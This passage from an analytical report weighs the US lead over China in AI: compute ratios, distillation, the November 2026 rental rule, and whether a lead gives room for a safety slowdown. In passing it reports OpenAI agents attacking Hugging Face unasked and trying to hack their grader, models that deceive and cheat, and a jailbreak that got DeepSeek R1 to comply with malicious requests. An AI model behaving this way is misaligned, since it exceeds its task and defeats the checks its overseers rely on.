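The logarithms reflect compound growth. If g is 13, a country with 13 times as much effective compute is one year ahead, and a country with 169 times as much (13 × 13) is two years ahead. Each doubling of the ratio adds 3.2 months to the lead.

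IFP's figures imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, because at that rate a 16-fold ratio corresponds to a 13-month lead. Other evidence supports this rate. The leading labs have been quadrupling their compute each year. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared algorithmic progress was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.2-fold a year, and multiplying the two rates gives almost 13. At that rate, the observed lead of 6.5 months corresponds to a 4-fold ratio, as if Chinese labs had a quarter of the American labs' compute instead of a sixteenth.

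IFP used a different method to reach its estimate of 13 months. According to ChinaTalk, it started from how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that IFP measured capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). IFP presumably estimated how many ECI points a 16-fold compute advantage is worth, then divided by the points the frontier gains each month. The two methods agree if ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, because g is then the increase in compute that produces a year's worth of points.

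The result is sensitive to the rate of growth, as this table shows.

| Compute ratio | Lead if effective compute grows 6-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 months | 6.5 months | 5 months |
| 7 | 13 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 16 | 19 months | 13 months | 10 months |

Faster progress shortens the lead in months even when the follower is just as far behind in compute. The estimated lead also depends on which compute ratio is used. The national ratio of about 7 gives a lead of only 9 months, which is closer to the real gap. But individual labs train the models, and the AI Futures Project argues that the relevant measure is the compute concentrated in a single project. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%.

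China could be 6.5 months behind and still take longer than that to reach today's American level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, separates a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's current performance, from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will need to match the leader. Published estimates are usually backward-looking and depend on the leader's past growth, while the forward-looking gap depends on the follower's future growth. IFP expects China's compute to grow about 1.9-fold in 2027. If algorithms also improve 3.2-fold, China's effective compute would grow about 6-fold, and closing a fourfold deficit would take about nine months.

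By the same numbers, the gap should widen. If American labs keep quadrupling their compute each year while Chinese labs grow theirs 1.9-fold, the ratio between them roughly doubles annually. That adds about three and a half months to the American lead each year, not counting any leaks.

Anthropic has argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the US tightens export controls and stops distillation. At the current pace of progress, a 24-month lead would require a 169-fold compute lead and no leaks, so the upper end looks unrealistic unless progress slows.

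### Comparing individual models

The formula works much less well for pairs of models. Epoch AI publishes ECI scores and, where possible, estimates of the compute used in training. American models rose from 130 points in June 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or about 17 points a year, so 1.4 points equal roughly a month of progress.

| Chinese model | American model | US compute as a multiple of China's | Lead by the formula | Actual US lead in score |
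|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 8 | 10 months | 2.3 points (under 2 months) |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 88 | 21 months | None (R1 ahead by 0.6) |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 14 | 12 months | 4.7 points (about 3 months) |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 104 | 22 months | 2.2 points (under 2 months) |

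In every row, the actual lead is much less than half the predicted one. Some of the shortfall is measurement error, since Epoch labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. xAI also seems to have got unusually little out of its large runs. But the main reason is that the table compares single training runs, while IFP's ratio of 16 covers all the compute the labs have. An American lab uses most of its compute to find methods that help its next model and, some months later, its rivals' models. The conversion therefore makes more sense for a whole lab over a year or two than for any one model.

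### The measured gap

Every model at the top of ECI since 2023 has been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

That wide range partly reflects release dates. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored about 145 in July 2025, roughly three months after OpenAI released o3, which scored 147. Moonshot and DeepSeek released models in November and December that also scored about 145, so the gap with o3 had grown to more than seven months. Scores are also uncertain by about two points either way, which is equivalent to more than a month of progress.

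Most estimates from late 2026 put the capability lead at four to nine months. The lowest comes from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate that the best openly available models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by 4.4 months in September. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but Epoch's figure for open models was also about four months.

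At the other end, Freedom Frequency put the gap at six to nine months in November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from the same month, suggested that it could grow to nine months. The article cited Artificial Analysis's index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In September the best open model had trailed by only three points, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so the two gaps are not comparable.

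The best American and Chinese models were close by March on Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's best model 1,464, which means that people would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the gap had shrunk to 2.7%, but that percentage means little because Arena uses a chess-style rating whose zero point is arbitrary. Everyday questions also do little to separate models that differ a lot on hard tasks.

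How close Kimi K3 looks to the frontier depends on the test. Moonshot said that K3 was comparable to the best American models, including Claude Fable. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best with open weights. But Heffernan reports that a joint assessment by the American and British governments found it significantly worse than the newest American models at cybersecurity. A lab that trains towards popular benchmarks can look closer to the frontier than it is, and government testers have less reason than developers to choose flattering tests.

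All these measures miss unreleased models. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly, so it adds about two months to the estimated American lead.

### What followers learn without distillation

Much of what a leading lab discovers becomes public. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, who blocks the wind. Chinese labs can read technical reports, adopt efficiency gains that American labs have already shown to work, hear which research directions are promising, and avoid paying for failed experiments.

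Waiting also makes data cheaper. Frontier labs pay a premium for new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and the sellers often offer the same tasks to others for far less several months later.

Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that such spillovers were too weak to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. The measured gap is consistent with that judgment. If a 16-fold compute disadvantage produces a capability gap equivalent to only a fourfold difference in compute, the spillovers together make up for about a factor of four.

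Researchers also carry knowledge when they change employers. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent appointed as its chief AI scientist, had worked at OpenAI, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Someone with that background knows which approaches failed, and companies seldom publish their failures. But American labs also attract many Chinese researchers with higher pay and more compute. The net effect on the US lead is hard to estimate in months.

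The evidence is weakest for theft. A House Foreign Affairs Committee report, described by ASIS International, examined how China develops AI and chips by legal and illegal means. Stolen weights could erase a lead almost immediately, since the thief would have the finished model. But Chinese models have stayed months behind on broad measures since 2023, which suggests that no Chinese lab has released a model built on the stolen weights of a current American one.

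*Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) groups remote access to chips with chip smuggling as a way to close the compute gap itself. IFP's ratio of 16 already includes chips rented abroad, and would be higher without them, so remote access cannot also explain why a 16-fold ratio gives only half the expected lead.

### Distillation

The best-documented way capabilities leak to competitors is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Toner (2026), in testimony to a Senate committee, described reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. In the most detailed report, Anthropic identified more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

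In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Alibaba was behind a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

Distillation saves compute because a rival can train directly on good solutions collected from a finished model, skipping much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024.

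In a distillation experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. IFP used DeepSeek's R1 distillation experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead.

That extrapolates a long way from the experiment, in which a small model learned from a much stronger teacher. A Chinese lab's flagship is only months behind the American model it learns from, so it has less to gain. The student also still needs compute. Its abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the developer can get and partly on the compute available to train on them, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers.

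IFP's arithmetic also implies that published methods, cheaper data and staff moving between labs did nothing to shorten the lead, because the predicted 13 months minus 6.5 months for distillation equals the observed lead. That is implausible, so either distillation shortens the lead by less than 6.5 months or the lead without any leaks would be longer than 13 months. ChinaTalk prefers the second explanation, arguing that Chinese labs gain more than 6.5 months from all the channels together.

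Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, similarly thinks that the gap, which researchers usually put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025 because Chinese labs distil each new American model. A steady lag is weak evidence for this, because the formula would also give a constant lag without distillation if both countries' effective compute grew at the same rate.

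Better evidence comes from agentic coding, where ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States. MiniMax's campaign focused on this area and made up about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. But any follower can catch up more easily in coding, because a lab can check programs automatically and use the results for reinforcement learning. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, though a model might pick up the name ChatGPT from ordinary web pages.

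Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot, over both distillation and restricted chips, entirely unfounded. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique and the American campaign against it as political. Some American companies agree in part. In a letter described in CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, technology companies rejected the charge that Kimi is built on stolen material and said that every major lab uses distillation. OpenAI signed the letter days later.

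These replies mostly dispute whether distillation is wrong and how far it explains Chinese success, and do little to rebut the claim that it happened. Toner describes the conduct as a breach of the companies' terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how to distil leading models. However, the detailed message counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and they don't measure how much the messages improved a model.

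Distillation may also make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in a memo that it lets companies release products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks. Kimi K3's weaker results in the government tests fit that warning, but they cannot show that distillation was the cause.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the hardest test for the claim that compute determines who leads. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. After R1 came out, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and many people concluded that China had caught up on a tiny budget.

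That conclusion rested on a figure of about $6 million. American companies were then spending tens of millions on training their models, according to 80,000 Hours. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 calculated a cost of $5.6 million by multiplying 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This covered only the final training of V3. The report stated that it excluded earlier research and failed experiments. It also excluded staff costs, the purchase of the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

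The figure is believable as the price of one training run. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reported chip-hours would supply that if the H800s ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is within the normal range for pretraining. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took between 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending. If the same was true of V3, the compute to develop it cost about $25 million to $58 million.

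V3 still took remarkably little compute to train. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, took about eight times as much by Epoch's speculative estimate, and an updated V3 scored higher nine months later. Shared algorithmic progress of 3.2-fold a year would explain a reduction of about 2.4-fold over nine months. The rest could come from DeepSeek's own engineering, lessons learned abroad or errors in the estimate.

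DeepSeek's R1 is a clearer case of a follower gaining on a leader. By the AI Futures Project's compute shares, OpenAI had 5 to 10 times as much compute as DeepSeek, so the formula would give it a lead of 7 to 11 months. But DeepSeek reproduced the idea of a reasoning model in about four months. This fits IFP's view that about half of a compute lead leaks, or a slightly larger leak.

DeepSeek fell behind after R1, which supports the view that chips still matter. Its V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, two weeks after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. That gap of about 9 points represents more than six months of progress. DeepSeek had shown that a company can follow quickly and at low cost, but it did not go on to lead.

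### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

The United States began a more direct test on 16 November 2026, when BIS issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It took effect three days later. ChinaTalk describes its main terms:

- Suppliers need a licence to provide chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute.
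- The rule covers Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and intermediaries that knowingly serve them.
- Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, which takes them to mid-February 2027. BIS will judge each application case by case and has published no criteria.
- Advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

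For now, the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

An exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks videos or products, could matter more. Suppliers need no licence if the customer uses the compute only for these systems. McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exemption would create a loophole "you can drive a Mack truck through". The same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, and the rule leaves BIS to check how customers use them. The data centre company DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a single technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this customer is ByteDance.

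ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of compute delay, meaning how much later Chinese companies reach a given level of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Its main estimate is six months. Each 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay corresponds to stopping a little over half of the rented compute. Uncertainty about the rule's reach accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

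A six-month delay in compute would widen the capability gap by much less than six months, because Chinese labs would keep getting better algorithms. If China's compute grows 1.9-fold a year, a six-month delay leaves it with about 27% less than it would have had, which by the formula widens the gap by about a month and a half. Even if its frontier compute were tripling every year, the gap would widen by less than three months. Losing all the rented chips at once would cut China's frontier-usable compute by a third and add about two months to the gap.

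Z.ai has already delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, which suggests that some Chinese customers have left. Tencent expects slower training, but Oracle had also cancelled Tencent's reported five-year lease on 100,000 chips in early November, before the rule came out. Moonshot paused new subscriptions before the rule, so the pause is not evidence of the rule's effect.

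Enforcement is the main unknown. Chinese firms have already rented computing capacity through intermediaries, and US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, one of the companies involved. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will use the rule fully, because Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang as chief executive a week after the rule came out.

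### Separating the rule from the fight against distillation

The American labs tightened their defences against distillation at almost the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. They have also moved to close a loophole, found in August, that exposed the reasoning to Chinese companies. Anthropic charges for requests that its models refuse, so failed attempts cost money too. It said early evidence showed distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data, and OpenAI said its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

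A 99% fall in data may reduce the benefit by less than 99%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on these reconstructions improved substantially. When an agent writes code, the customer can still see most of its actions, because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine.

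The two measures should nevertheless leave different traces.

| | Rule on rented compute | Defences against distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What Chinese labs lose | Chips in large clusters | Answers from stronger models |
| Likely growth in the gap | About 1.5 months by the end of 2028, at ChinaTalk's headline delay | Up to 6.5 months if distillation stopped completely, on IFP's estimate |
| First signs | Smaller training runs, later releases, limits on users | Weaker models for the same training compute, especially in reasoning |
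| Labs most exposed | Start-ups that rent their chips | Labs that collected the most data from American models |

On these figures, an effective block on distillation would matter several times as much as the rental rule. But the 6.5-month estimate is the less reliable of the two, and defences against distillation are easier to get around than a chip shortage.

DeepSeek may be the most useful comparison. It is moving to Huawei's chips, which makes it less dependent on foreign data centres, and The Information reported that the new defences against distillation have become a problem for it. If DeepSeek fell behind while labs that rely on rented chips kept pace, those defences would be the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei's chips could also slow DeepSeek down. The November rule also ended a self-certification system for chip manufacturers, and TSMC and Samsung have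 paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, so some labs may lose other chips too.

The claim that a compute lead brings a capability lead would gain support if the labs that lost the most rented chips fell further behind than similar labs that kept theirs. It would also gain support if Chinese training runs shrank and weaker models followed. It would lose support if Chinese labs clearly lost most of both their rented compute and their distilled data but still trailed by only four to seven months at the end of 2027. That would mean the methods they develop or copy openly make up for far more compute than IFP assumes.

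A change in the overall gap will be hard to interpret on its own. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, so an extra month and a half would be hard to detect. Faster growth in American compute could also widen it by several months a year without any new rule. If RAND's Heim is right, the rule may first affect how many models Chinese labs can train and how many users they can serve. If Johor's data centres fill up again with Chinese customers under the recommender carve-out, a steady gap would not be evidence that compute matters little, because the labs would never have lost access to it.

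## Whether a lead gives room for caution

Some supporters of a compute lead say it would also make AI safer. They argue that a country well ahead can slow down to test and secure its models without losing first place, while a country level with its rival cannot. The argument has three premises:

1. The lead amounts to some months of progress.
2. The leader can trade those months for safer models.
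3. The leader will choose to make the trade.

The first premise is fairly secure, since most estimates from late 2026 put the American lead at four to nine months, but the other two are in dispute.

### Anthropic's case

The best-known advocate is Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, progress had sped up sharply since the summer because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the internet.

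Amodei proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

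The lead limits how far the democracies can slow down on their own. In a passage that Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes, Amodei warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if the democracies slowed by more than their lead, so he wanted the lead to be as large as possible.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued similarly that in a close race, companies feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. The company also doubted that Chinese labs were as careful as American ones. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

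Anthropic would profit from chip controls, which hurt its Chinese competitors, and from a speed limit on every frontier company, which would tend to preserve their current ranking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal, and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

The company has accepted some delay, however. In November, the month it went public, it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days.

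### What safety measures cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that ordinary safety rules cost almost nothing. He meant laws such as California's SB 53, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, about a thousandth of the cost of training GPT-6, which he guessed at $25 billion to $75 billion.

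People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. An American model that could have been 10 times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large.

Alexander's figure for training cost is almost certainly too high, since Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion. But his conclusion still holds, because if half that budget goes to research and development, $25 million is only a thousandth of that half. His estimate does depend on the rules staying light. He conceded that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such measures together could tip a close race.

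Measures that take time use up more of a lead. If a measure delays American progress while Chinese labs keep their pace, the lead shrinks by the length of the delay. A six-week delay would use up 23% of a six-month lead.

However, delaying one step of development may delay overall progress by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the lab's research continued. Waiting 14 days before using new models for AI research caused a longer delay, because the lab had to work without its best available researcher, the new model.

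The table compares these estimates with the loss from giving up compute. The compute rows assume that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the rate implied by IFP's figures.

| Measure | Delay to American progress | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to costs (Alexander) | about 3 days | about 2% |
| Six-week delay to pretraining (Lifland) | 2 to 3 days | 1% to 2% |
| 14-day wait, until AI research is fully automated (Lifland) | 2 weeks | 8% |
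| 14-day wait, until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 15% |
| Labs give up a quarter of their compute | 1.3 months | 22% |
| 60-to-90-day wait, until AI research is fully automated (Lifland) | 2 months | 33% |
| Labs give up half their compute | 3.2 months | 54% |
| 60-to-90-day wait, until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months | 58% to 83% |
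| Amodei's extra year or two | 12 to 24 months | 200% to 400% |

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei recommended making the 60-to-90-day wait a legal requirement. Lifland's figures for it are medians with wide uncertainty, and assume the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement to a model. On those figures, a six-month lead would be long enough for the wait, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The United States could get that much extra time only if China slowed down too or the lead grew several times larger.

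### Whether China would keep its pace

The table probably overstates how much of the American lead a slowdown would lose, because Chinese labs learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk compared two kinds of slowdown. If American labs held finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have no new American models to learn from for about six months, and the gap might hardly change. If American labs gave up compute, or stopped using AI to automate research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it.

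A lab gives up less by delaying releases than by slowing development, but delaying releases also does less for safety. It protects the public from a dangerous product but not from an accident inside the lab, where capabilities keep growing. Amodei's main worry is that AI would build its successors faster than people can understand them, and that work happens before release.

The United States may also regain part of any lead it gives up. If the American labs' compute advantage keeps roughly doubling each year, the country could give up a little over three months of progress annually and stay as far ahead as it is now.

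Faster progress would reduce the room for caution that a lead gives. The Straits Times reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If Chinese labs also doubled their speed, they could close the present gap in half the time. A six-month lead would then last three months, and a 90-day wait would use all of it.

### What a few months can achieve

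Extra time is useful only if researchers know what to do with it. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the dangers that worry people now. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study these behaviors.

During its delay of a few weeks, Anthropic moved staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work was useful, but it mostly applied known methods more thoroughly. Lifland doubts that anyone will know within a year or two how to make AI that far surpasses people reliably safe, and expects the work to need a slowdown of many years. No plausible American lead is that long, so Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate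 a slowdown with China.

A lead can also help without any slowdown, by giving defenders time to prepare. IFP made this point in August, responding to more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies who had asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimated that by the end of 2026 Chinese organisations would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. That would leave Americans about four months to fix the flaws such a model could exploit.

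IFP did not think the evidence yet justified a slowdown. It proposed that the government and companies decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff out of that work, to serve existing models to more people or to make AI research safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

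IFP thought a larger lead would help by making such precautions easier to justify. It estimated that a tenfold compute advantage was giving the United States a lead of about eight months, and that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with action against distillation, might extend the lead to more than two years. The two-year estimate is best read as an upper limit, since a lead that long would require a compute advantage of about 169 to 1.

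### Whether a leader would slow down

Qian doubts that any lead would seem large enough. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that stronger export controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but when Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have trailed on broad measures throughout the past year, yet Americans have kept describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian concludes that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

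Qian traces the fear to popular beliefs about Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but lacks the advanced chips to use it for AI. People also point to prominent researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's supposed wealth of data doesn't help much either, because Chinese makes up only about 1% of web content and labs in both countries pretrain on largely the same internet.

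The table above supports Qian on one point. The present lead of roughly six months is already long enough for every measure that Amodei has put a number on, so anyone who wants a larger lead before adopting them has to explain why. Anthropic wrote in May of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but by September Amodei was calling for a slowdown with a lead of only about six.

Anthropic's measures so far are modest, though. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought slowing only to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Anthropic also describes its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar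 la IA de frontera*.

A company also has to consider its domestic rivals, who may be only weeks behind. A six-month national lead is of little use to Anthropic if OpenAI overtakes it in the meantime. The lead therefore gives room for caution only if the American labs slow down together. This is one reason Amodei wants legislation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind, supported his September proposal. However, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposed slowing down because the United States had to keep its advantage, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

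IFP's thresholds would avoid part of the problem Qian describes, because they depend on what AI can do and not on how far behind China is. But a government that feared losing the race could still set them too high, or fail to act when a lab crossed one.

### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

Pursuing a lead may create the pressure that the lead is supposed to relieve. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar objection about companies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic's effort to stay in front pushes others to race. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better safety practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

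China's first public reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. This is some evidence that Chinese leaders will distrust an American call for caution that comes with export controls.

Anthropic expects the opposite, that safety talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. The record is too short to show which view is right. The White House agreed with China in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, while American chip controls were in force, so controls do not rule out cooperation. But a hotline requires much less of either side than a joint slowdown would.

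The objection applies much more to a lead gained by going faster than to one gained by slowing a rival. If American labs automate their research as fast as they can, they bring forward the dangers that the lead was meant to give them time to handle. Export controls lengthen the lead by slowing China, without requiring American labs to go any faster, which is why some of the sharpest critics of racing support them. Mowshowitz backs three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If China refuses a deal, Lifland's fallback is to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing, while also working to slow China down.
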